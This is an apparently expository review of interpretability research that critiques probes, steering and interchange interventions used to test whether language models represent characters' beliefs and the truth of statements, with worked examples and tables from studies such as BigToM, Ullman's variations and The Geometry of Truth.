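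Overfitting alone is a poor explanation for a score of 20%. A probe that has memorised irrelevant details of its training set should score at chance on new stories, which is 50% on balanced data. To score 20%, it must have learned something that consistently leads to the wrong answer on those stories.

This could happen if some rows of a story are in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose an early layer contains information about s and a but the model hasn't combined them yet, so the probe's score is a sum, α + β_s s + β_a a, and a positive score means "true". Suppose also that the training set contains three of Noor's four rows and the probe fits them all:

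- Noor sees the swap, almond milk (true): α + β_s + β_a > 0
- Noor sees the swap, oat milk (false): α + β_s < 0
- Noor doesn't see it, almond milk (false): α + β_a < 0

The remaining row, in which Noor doesn't see the swap and the statement mentions oat milk, has the score α. We can write this as

α = (α + β_s) + (α + β_a) − (α + β_s + β_a),

which is two negative numbers minus a positive one, and therefore negative. The probe answers "false", but the right label is "true". By the same reasoning, it gets the missing row wrong whichever row we leave out.

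Neither team states whether it kept all versions of a story on the same side of the split. Bortoletto and colleagues found that stopping training after fewer than ten steps brought accuracy back to 50% for Llama-2-7B-chat. That fits their explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the probe was learning individual stories, which takes time. If the split did divide stories, the higher accuracies at later layers also weren't measured on entirely new stories and might be too high.

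### What the controls leave open

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls. They shuffled the character labels and retrained the probes, which then scored at chance. They also used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which the activations vary most, and trained probes on only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. For Llama-2, a small number of components was generally enough to recover most of the original accuracy. They conclude that the probes capture structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations.

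Probe capacity was a reasonable concern, because BigToM's 200 stories, with two versions of each and two statements per version, provide at most 800 examples, while an activation in Llama-2-70B has 8,192 entries. Reducing the number of dimensions is a sensible way to address this, but shuffling the labels is not, because on balanced data any probe averages 50% on shuffled labels, whatever its capacity.

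Neither control rules out reliance on surface cues. A probe that relies on one also falls to chance on shuffled labels, as the probe that reads only the word "not" does. Principal components keep whatever varies most between examples, which may well include the wording of a statement. A probe that relied on a word such as "damaged" could therefore produce the same results on both controls as those seen here.

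For Pythia, shuffling couldn't have supported the conclusion in any case, because Bortoletto and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on the real character labels was too low for the probes to be selective. The evidence that models represent what characters believe therefore comes mostly from the six Llama-2 models.

The 95% from the smallest Pythia is a reason to suspect that the oracle label is easy to predict from the wording. The model has six layers and answers BigToM's questions badly. When the character saw the change, and no grasp of another person's mistake was needed, it picked the right one of two answers only 41% of the time. It might still follow the stories and be unable to use the answer format. But the stories themselves suggest a simpler explanation. Zhu and colleagues list questions that Mistral got wrong before steering and right afterwards. The first nine offer these pairs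 of answers:

| Character | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi | ripe mangoes on the branch | no ripe mangoes |
| Aniket | healthy coral | damaged coral |
| Juan | ripe and perfect tomatoes | crushed and unsuitable tomatoes |
| Cheng | projector ready to use | projector turned off |
| Isabela | powdered sugar in the bag | flour in the bag |
| Mei | a pearl in the oyster | an empty oyster |
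| Heiwa | a calm sea full of fish | the fish have moved away |
| Fatima | kiln off and cool | kiln unexpectedly hot |
| Aiko | fresh, colorful flowers | wilted flowers |

The oracle label is always "true" for the right-hand column. In eight of the nine stories, a reader could pick that column without reading the story, by choosing the answer in which something is missing, spoiled or not as it should be. The exception is Isabela's bag of flour, and Noor's two kinds of milk would be another. We can't infer how common this pattern is in BigToM from nine stories on a list selected for Mistral's mistakes. But a probe could achieve much of the 95% accuracy by distinguishing answers that describe a problem from answers that don't.

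Neither team reports the score of a classifier trained only on the statements, which would show how much of the oracle score comes from the statements' wording. For the character label, that classifier would score about 50%, because each statement is true for the character in one version and false in the other. A better text baseline for that label would also take the sentence about what the character saw as input, and be flexible enough to combine the two. It could then learn that "damaged" goes with "true" when the character notices and with "false" when she doesn't. Until someone runs this second baseline, we don't know how much of Llama-2's 80% such a rule could explain.

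### Four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompt in four ways and repeated the probing. They expected two of the changes to lower accuracy and two to raise it. Results for the character label in Llama-2 were as follows, and those in Pythia were similar:

| Variant | What changes | Expected effect | Character accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ten random tokens before the statement | lower | generally lower |
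| Misleading | a second statement, taken from another story | lower | lower in every model |
| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | higher | generally lower |
| Initial belief | a sentence in the story giving the character's belief before the change | higher | higher |

Accuracy on the oracle label stayed high throughout, falling only to around 95% with the misleading statement. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the models have robust representations of the oracle's beliefs but brittle representations of other people's beliefs.

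They don't give the size of the changes for the character label. They plot accuracy by layer for each model, without a table or error bars, and they trained the probes with one random seed. If they held out a fifth of 800 examples, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of a few points between two curves could be due to chance. The drop with the misleading statement is the easiest result to trust because it appears in every model.

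But that drop may come from where the probe is applied rather than from how the model represents beliefs. The researchers record the activation at the final token, and in their example the prompt ends with "The water valve is closed." The probe therefore has to recover Noor's belief about the milk from the end of a sentence about a valve. The model may have represented her belief well at the end of the first statement but carried little of that information to the final token. A probe at the earlier position would give the same result as on the original prompt, because these models process text from left to right and later words can't affect earlier activations.

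The random tokens and the time specification are fairer tests because they leave the final words of the prompt unchanged. The time specification, "In the end", is the more natural of the two. The label already records Noor's belief at the end of the story, so the phrase shouldn't change anything, but accuracy generally fell. Bortoletto and colleagues apparently trained new probes for each variant. If so, the fall can't have come from reusing an old probe with the wrong direction, and the label must have become harder to read with any linear probe at that position. They didn't check whether the models' answers about the characters also got worse.

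Their explanation of the time specification contains a mistake. They write that if Noor doesn't witness the swap, she will in the end believe the pitcher contains almond milk, and they label this "true", but she would believe it contains oat milk. The mistake was already in an earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), and remains in the published version. Zhu and colleagues label the same case correctly. The mistake probably didn't affect the data. If the labels were reversed whenever the character misses the change, the character label would match the oracle label in all four rows and probes would predict both equally well, but the two scores are far apart.

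Unlike the other variants, stating the initial belief makes the task easier. In the original story, the model has to infer from Noor's actions that she thought the pitcher held oat milk. The new version includes the sentence "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oatmilk", and the statement for the probe, in the paper's example, is "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk." Matching the two sentences gives the right label when Noor misses the swap and the wrong one when she sees it. Matching alone would therefore score 50%, but a model that also registers whether she saw the swap has enough information to label both cases correctly. The rise in accuracy shows that the probes do better when the story supplies half of that information. Stories in which matching phrases doesn't help would avoid this ambiguity.

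It is unclear how the statement was worded. The example in the body of the paper is "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but the default prompt in the appendix begins with "Noor believes". When Noor misses the swap, the statement that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk is true, but the oracle label for oat milk is "false" because the pitcher now contains almond milk. With the appendix wording, the character probe therefore detects whether the whole sentence about Noor is true, and the oracle probe detects whether the part after "believes" is true.

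The comparison between robust oracle representations and brittle representations of the character's belief is also less fair than it looks. The oracle label doesn't depend on what the character saw, it may be partly predictable from single words, and probe accuracy on it starts near 100%, so that accuracy can more easily stay high under small disturbances. A fair comparison would use an oracle question that is as hard as the character question and also requires the model to combine two facts.

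### Steering the answers

Bortoletto and colleagues finally tried to improve the models' answers with contrastive activation addition, a steering method that doesn't need a probe. For each story p they took a right answer c⁺ and a wrong answer c⁻ and averaged the difference between the activations at layer l:

v_l = (1/N) Σ [a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻)],

where N is the number of stories. They then added a multiple of v_l to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. The share of stories for which the Llama-2 models got both versions right, in percent, rose in every case:

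| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44 | 54 |
| 7B-chat | 55 | 57 |
| 13B | 35 | 66 |
| 13B-chat | 47 | 91 |
| 70B | 78 | 95 |
| 70B-chat | 56 | 89 |

The vectors also helped on two related tasks that the researchers hadn't computed them for. On the harder one, working out a character's belief from her actions, Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 31% to 87%. The vectors can't produce such gains just by making the model favour the situation before the change, because that would make its answers worse whenever the character sees the change.

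The vector may reflect right answers more than other people's beliefs, since it is the average difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Steering also improved Llama-2-13B's score from 52% to 85% on questions about characters who saw the change, whose beliefs are therefore true. For the weakest models, question format may also affect the scores. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% on all three tasks, on each version separately and on both together, which suggests that it always picked the same option letter.

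To check that steering doesn't harm other abilities, Bortoletto and colleagues used stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. They report improvements for all twelve models. But each model's scores (with and without steering), steering layer and steering strength exactly match those reported for ordinary stories in which the character sees the change. Twelve exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of results was probably copied from the other by accident. The control needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

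## What do stricter stories and edits to the activations add?

A language model can pass a false-belief test without tracking anyone's belief. Suppose a story reads, "Ben paints the cup red. Anna paints the cup blue. Carol sees Anna but not Ben," and the question is what colour Carol thinks the cup is. A model that repeats the last colour will correctly answer "blue". If a story mentions only one colour, the model can copy it. If the story resembles the famous examples from psychology, the model may recognise the template and name the place where the object used to be, because that is nearly always the right answer in such stories.

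A probe trained on such stories could be detecting the same things. Researchers have responded by writing stories in which the shortcuts fail and by editing activations to find out which information a model uses.

### Familiar stories with a small change

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer became wrong. In one original, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to Sam believing that the bag holds chocolate and 98% to John thinking that the cat is in the basket, both of which are right. It then gave much the same answers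 to the altered stories, where they are wrong:

| Story | Ullman's change | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes her | chocolate | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | the first container | 94% |
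| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | basket | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark | basket | 99% |

The question about Mark is the best test for template recognition because it adds no difficulty, since Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that a model exposed to many such stories may have learned that people look for things where they aren't. He also argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. For example, a machine that gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised the answers.

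The wording of the question mattered too. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly continued "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%). An earlier version of the paper reported "chocolate" instead, and Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences.

Template recognition doesn't explain every failure. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Newer models also do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering failed completely only on the cat stories with transparent containers or with the cat on top. In one failure, Claude's reasoning summary described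 the story as "a classic false belief task". That sounds like template recognition, although the paper's explanation is that the scene is difficult to visualise.

### Two colours in random order

In their July 2026 preprint *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han designed their stories to block copying and repetition. Each false-belief story mentions two colours, and which comes last is random. They report accuracy separately for the two orders and call the difference the order gap.

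The order gap reveals repetition that an average can hide. Suppose a model repeats the last colour in a share r of the stories and tracks what Carol saw in the rest. It gets every story right when the correct colour comes last, and a share 1 − r right when it comes first. Averaged over both orders,

accuracy = 1 − r/2 and order gap = r.

Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, had a high accuracy of 0.87 on the stories about Carol, but its order gap was 0.28. By the formula, a model that repeats the last colour in 28% of stories would have an accuracy of 0.86, so repetition could explain nearly all of Qwen2.5-3B's advantage in the easier order. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order.

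To check for copying, Steele and colleagues used a harder question about what one person thinks another believes. In their example, Ben believes a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to name the colour Anna would expect Ben to say. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.28 on these items, below the 0.50 expected from guessing between the two colours, and tended to answer with the true colour. It scored 0.94 on a version with only one colour. A test with only one-colour items would have made this model look competent at a task it can't do.

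A model can also pass one template and fail another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 on the question about nested beliefs in this form. When the story was about someone moving an object, the model scored between 0.57 and 0.65 with an order gap of 0.6 to 0.7, so it was mostly answering by position.

Probe datasets need the same precautions. BigToM's stories always describe the original situation before the change, so a probe could get the oracle label right by detecting which situation was described last.

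### How much can a model learn from text alone?

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) also balanced the order of mention, and they tested 41 open models. In their stories, one character puts an object in one place and a second character moves it while the first is either present or away. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places. Because the order was balanced, a model that always chose the place mentioned last would score 50%.

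The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. In 14 of the models, the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether the character had been present. Accuracy rose with model size, by about 8 percentage points for a tenfold increase in parameters. Asking instruction-trained models a question instead of having them complete a sentence added about 3 points on average but didn't raise the top score.

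Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could fully account for people's answers. They predicted the answers from each model's probabilities, and found that adding the character's presence or absence improved the prediction for every model. They conclude that the statistics of language can explain some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what others know.

That conclusion holds for these models but may not extend to larger ones. Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the stories about Carol, though they tested each model on only 60 items. Their task is probably easier because they state outright who saw what, while Trott and colleagues leave the reader to infer this from who was in the room.

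Both people and models were more likely to name the original place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the book being moved. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. It probably arises because people often say "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or wrong. A probe dataset that uses "thinks" more often in false-belief stories than in true-belief ones would therefore contain a cue unrelated to what the character saw.

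### Outdated minds and outdated records

Neuroscientists use stories about photographs taken before something changed as a control for stories about false beliefs, because both involve outdated representations. A brain region that responds to the false-belief stories but not to the photograph stories is more likely to process information about minds than outdated information in general.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (February 2026) applied this method to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. In one of their false-photograph stories, a printed bus schedule is out of date because the transit agency has moved Route 9 to an hour later. The question is whether the bus departs earlier or later according to the printed schedule. The reader has to keep the record separate from reality, as with a false belief, but nobody's mind is involved.

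The researchers looked for units (single entries of a layer's output) whose activation differed between stories about mental states and control stories. In the set built around false beliefs, the photographs were one of four controls. The others described people, described objects, or asked for the mechanical cause of an event.

The way these controls are combined matters. In the simple version, the researchers pooled all the control stories and calculated one t-statistic per unit, which measures how large a difference is relative to the variation in the data. A unit that responds equally to false beliefs and false photographs could still pass, because it differs from the other three controls. The stricter version compares every set of mental-state stories with every set of control stories and keeps the smallest result:

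m_i = min over j, k of t_i(target set j, control set k).

If a unit had t-values of 9, 8 and 7 against three controls but only 0.3 against the photographs, its score would be 0.3 and it would fail. But the rule as they describe it ranks units by the absolute value of m_i, so a unit that responds much more strongly to the photographs than to false beliefs could have a large negative score and still be selected.

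They then set the selected units to zero in 20 models and measured the effect on other tasks. On average across models and story sets, performance fell on tasks about mental states and on tasks about implied meaning, such as irony. It fell more than when they set the same number of unresponsive units to zero. They take this as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

The extra effect was small. For tasks about mental states, the estimated drop was 0.25 on the log-odds scale that such regressions normally use, only 0.06 more than the drop from the unresponsive units. A model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 64.5% instead of 66%.

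The units also don't seem specific to beliefs. In most cases, switching them off harmed entity tracking (remembering which box contains which object) the most. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't report a separate result for the false photographs, and the simple and strict versions had similar effects, so we don't know whether any of these units distinguish a person's outdated belief from an outdated schedule.

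### Swapping part of an activation

Setting units to zero can damage a model in many ways at once. An interchange intervention is more precise, because it replaces one part of an activation with the corresponding part of the model's activation on another text.

In an example from Steele and colleagues, a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers also run a version in which the cup is red. They copy a small part of the activation from the red run into the blue run and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer changes to "red", that part is enough to control the colour in the answer.

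The part they copy is a subspace, meaning a small set of directions in the activation. Let a be the activation in the blue run, d the activation in the red run, and R a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The model continues from

a′ = a + Rᵀ(Rd − Ra).

For instance, if a = (2, 5, 1), d = (−3, 4, 7) and the subspace is the first entry, then a′ = (−3, 5, 1). In practice, the subspaces have about eight dimensions and don't line up with single entries. The researchers find them with distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts R until the swap produces the other run's answer as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researchers measure the result on stories they didn't use in the search.

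### Separate places for the colour and the point of view

Steele and colleagues applied this method to stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained one subspace to control the answer about Anna's belief, then tested it on the question about reality. They report that the effect on the other question was 89 to 95% of the effect on the question used in training, although their table lists 87% for the model OLMo-2-7B, averaged over both directions. This subspace, which they call a value slot, controls the colour in the answer but not whether the model answers about Anna's belief or about reality.

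They found a different kind of subspace at the last token of the question, which they call a router. To test it, they copied this subspace from a text about another object in another colour. If it carried a colour, the answer should change to the other object's colour. Instead, the model kept to the colours of its own story and switched between Anna's view and reality. The table shows the pattern with invented colours:

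| Question | What is copied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | value slot from a green story | blue | green |
| "In fact the cup is" | value slot from a green story | red | green |
| "The cup is" | router from a belief about a yellow hat | red | blue |
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | router from a fact about a yellow hat | blue | red |

The router swaps succeeded on every test item in all three main models. The subspace that switches answers to the character's view is distinct from the one that switches them to reality, since using one in place of the other had at most 16% of the effect.

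This is a problem for a probe that decodes the value. If a probe trained to predict the colour in Anna's belief reads the value slot, it might be highly accurate on questions about Anna, but it would be detecting a colour rather than a belief. It could decode the true colour just as reliably when the question is about reality. Steering along the probe's direction could also change the model's answers about reality, and an experimenter who asks only about Anna would not notice.

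The finding about the value slot may be less surprising than it sounds. Steele and colleagues say in one place that the swap happens at the moment of answering and in another that it happens at the value token. If the subspace only holds the colour the model is about to output, it would control both answers. The router result is more informative, because the model has to look up a colour that the copied text doesn't contain.

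They also separated beliefs that a story states from beliefs the model has to infer. When the belief had to be inferred, changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the story stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw whom made no difference. In the base models, subspaces trained on stated beliefs still had 74 to 97% of their normal effect on inferred ones, and subspaces trained on inferred beliefs had a similar effect on stated ones. The model apparently needs an extra step to infer a belief but ends up with much the same representation.

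All these results come from testing models with 7 or 14 billion parameters on very simple sentences about a few colours or materials. The base models needed worked examples in the prompt to answer questions about both belief and reality.

### How a model looks up the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the inference in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. A simplified version has Bob fill a bottle with beer, then Carla fill a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

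Their main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it brings together the marks for Carla, the cup and the drink. When the question arrives, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup and first retrieves only the mark "second drink". A few layers later, it uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback, which resembles a computer program storing an address and fetching its contents when needed.

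An interchange intervention provides the best evidence. The researchers ran a second story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that Carla's tea came first and the answer was "tea". They then copied the activation at the final token into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activation contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied information must have been "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

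A probe for the name of the drink could therefore fail at those middle layers even though the model is about to answer correctly. If every story in a dataset had the same order, a probe could succeed by reading "first" or "second". Randomising the order, as Steele and colleagues do, would expose a probe that relies on this shortcut.

When the story says that one character can see the other, the model does a further lookback. It gives the sentence about visibility its own mark, which it uses at later tokens to retrieve information about the character being watched. Prakash and colleagues found that between layers 24 and 31, replacing the mark only in the sentence or only in the later tokens had no effect, but replacing it in both did. They haven't established exactly what information the model retrieves.

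The experiments use 80 stories that the model already answers correctly, so they explain only its successes. The stories also mostly involve ignorance rather than false belief, because each container gets only one drink and the right answer for a character who didn't see it is "unknown". However, Prakash and colleagues report finding the mechanism in BigToM stories and in two other models.

### Information that the model doesn't use

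Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe to tell whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. It was right every time in every layer from 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as expected, because the words before the colour show which sentence it is in. But the value slot at the value token doesn't separate belief from reality, so we can't infer from the probe's perfect score how the model chooses between them.

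Training does not specifically remove information that a network doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by comparing networks trained on tasks that did or didn't require a grammatical property, such as verb tense. Probes for the property were about equally accurate in both cases.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed a more direct test, removing a property from the activations to see whether the model's output changes. It removed information such as parts of speech from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. High probe accuracy for a property was a poor guide to whether removing it affected these predictions.

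The best evidence for the router also comes from removal. When Steele and colleagues removed the matching subspace from OLMo-2-7B's activations, the model's accuracy fell from 0.956 to zero on questions about belief and from 1.000 to 0.022 on questions about reality. The answers shifted towards the other point of view. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the router from the wrong position, had almost no effect.

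Interventions have a problem similar to that of powerful probes. The search for a subspace is a form of training, so it may find directions that force the desired answer when swapped but that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues call this an expressive fit. To guard against it, they allow only linear subspaces and compare each one with a random subspace. This is a weak baseline, because eight random directions among about 4,000 capture only around 0.2% of a typical difference between two activations. A stricter baseline would run the same search on a network with random weights, as researchers have done for probes.

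The removal test is harder to explain as an expressive fit, because it adds nothing from another text. But the researchers ran it on only two models, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had an accuracy of just 0.60 for belief and 0.77 for reality before they removed anything. They also report that copying a belief router into a question that was already about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer, although it should have changed nothing.

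## Does a truth probe find more than the wording gives away?

Researchers train truth probes on single sentences, which contain fewer surface cues than stories but still contain some. For example, most of the training sentences ending in "China" might happen to be true.

### Building a probe from lists of statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their lists to guard against this cue. For each large city they wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They drew the wrong countries at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so "China" ends about as many false statements as true ones. Their other lists pair Spanish words with right or wrong English translations, compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, or insert "not" into the statements about cities and translations.

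They ran the statements through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the full stop. To find this position, they had copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checked which copies moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In symbols, their mass-mean probe is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p = σ(θ · a),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements, and a is an activation minus the overall average.

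An invented example shows why Marks and Tegmark didn't use logistic regression. Suppose truth shifts only the first entry of an activation, up or down by 1, while the topic shifts both entries together, up or down by 3. The true statements then give (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the false ones give (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference θ is (2, 0), which is the truth direction. But θ classifies only two of the four statements correctly, because the topic shifts the first entry more than truth does. Logistic regression would settle near the direction (1, −1), which cancels the topic and gets all four right but isn't the truth direction. When the test statements come from the same list as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct for this interference with the inverse of the covariance matrix, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹a). On other lists they use θ without this correction.

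To steer the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark added directions learned from the city statements and their negations to its activations on false translation statements. The mass-mean direction moved the model's answers 85% of the way to its answers for true statements, while the logistic regression direction moved them 33%, although the two probes classified about equally well. This is good evidence that the model uses what the mass-mean direction represents, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, moved the answers 70% of the way.

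### Adding the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell had reported in 2023 that a small neural network could classify statements on one topic after training only on other topics. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this probe on LLaMA-30B, a model with 60 layers, and got similar results. They then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of these were true, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent:

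| Layer | Science facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negated company statements in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

As with the character probes that scored far below chance, an accuracy of 37% means that the probe had learned something that points the wrong way, here in negated sentences. A probe that detected whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would do this, because "not" reverses the label and leaves the association unchanged. Suppose the probe has accuracy a on the original facts, ignores "not" in a share s of the negated ones, and handles the rest as well as before. Then

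accuracy on negations = (1 − s)a + s(1 − a).

With a = 0.821 and an accuracy of 0.373, this crude model gives s ≈ 0.70 as an estimate of how often the probe behaved as if "not" were missing. High selectivity would not have revealed the problem, since the probe did predict the training labels.

Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training set brought accuracy to only 53–60%, even though the set now also contained the affirmative version of every negated statement in the test.

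Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, with outputs p⁺ and p⁻, to minimise the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe can make both terms small by giving 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. At two of the three layers the probes did almost exactly that, with average outputs of 0.97 and 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 and 0.01 for negated ones. Their accuracy was 55% and 57%. The method includes a normalisation step that should hide which sentences contain a negation, but here it didn't work.

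### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and close association, such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". The two agree in affirmative statements and conflict in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell them apart. Training on statements together with their opposites raised average accuracy on other lists. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly with negated statements about translations, but adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also helped, although the number statements look nothing like those in the other lists. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report 94% accuracy on simple statements with a probe that also models polarity (whether a statement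 is affirmative or negated).

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the language model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B passed on four, Llama-3.1-70B on five, and its instruction-trained version on all six. In the stronger models, the kind of probe hardly mattered.

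The trend with capability is plausible, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass. Marks and Tegmark's results also fit the trend less well, since their mass-mean probe for cities scored 75% on negated cities in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All the probes passed for Llama-3.1-8B, usually with higher scores for "and". These results are weak evidence about whether the model represents the logic. A probe that simply added up how true each half is would rank every true statement above every false one when "and" and "or" are tested separately. True "and" statements have two true halves and false ones have at most one, while true "or" statements have at least one true half and false ones have none. Even a probe that used only the second half would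 reach an AUROC of 0.79 on lists balanced the way Marks and Tegmark balanced theirs. A better test would mix the two kinds in one list, because a pair with one true half is true with "or" but false with "and".

A more useful control in the same study replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. On statements about animals, AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. A network with random weights still preserves some information about the words, so the wording of these statements probably reveals little about whether they are true.

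### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

*How High Is 0.6?*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Pranjal Garg, measures the contribution of wording directly. Its text floor is the score of a classifier that sees simple features of the text and no activations, and learns from the same training examples as the probe. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is called the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

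U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe gets 90 of 100 statements right, a wording classifier gets 60, and a perfect score is possible. Then U = (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75. If the wording classifier got 85 right instead, the probe's U would be 5/15 = 0.33.

The ceiling matters when some data contain less information than others. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total weight of the evidence. On a new kind of data, the probe's share of explained variance fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in explained variance doesn't show that the representation got worse.

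Comparing a probe with a floor can understate what the activations add if they have lost some of the wording. If the text features alone give 70% accuracy, the activations alone also give 70%, and both together give 90%, U is zero even though the activations clearly add something. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and other researchers proposed in 2021, measures the gain from adding the activations to the baseline, which is 20 points in this example. Garg used both methods on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of a board game in which discs change colour. Knowing who placed each disc, but not the later colour changes, was enough to predict 77% of the squares correctly as black, white or empty. A linear probe that was also given the activations did no better. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", adding the activations raised accuracy from 81% to 99%.

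### Truth probes against the floor

For the truth datasets, Garg's text features were single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and sequences of two to four characters. The ceiling is unknown, because nobody can learn a fact such as Baghdad's location from the probe's training data alone. Garg sets it to 1, which makes a positive U too small if the true ceiling is lower. A floor based on weak text features makes U too large, so the values are approximate.

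A classifier that sees only the wording scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on seven of Marks and Tegmark's eleven true-or-false datasets, where guessing gives about 0.5. It scored 0.62 on a list of miscellaneous claims and 0.65 on the Spanish translations, though the second figure comes from only about 70 test statements. On the number comparisons, it scored much higher, with 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". In the "larger than" dataset, a sentence that starts "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true, and one that ends "than fifty-two" usually is too, so a classifier can do very well by adding up such cues. A high probe score within either number dataset is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects truth.

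Transfer between datasets is more informative, because most wording cues don't carry over. Here the text classifier trains on the same source list as the probe, and both face a new one:

| Training list | Test list | Text floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
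| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
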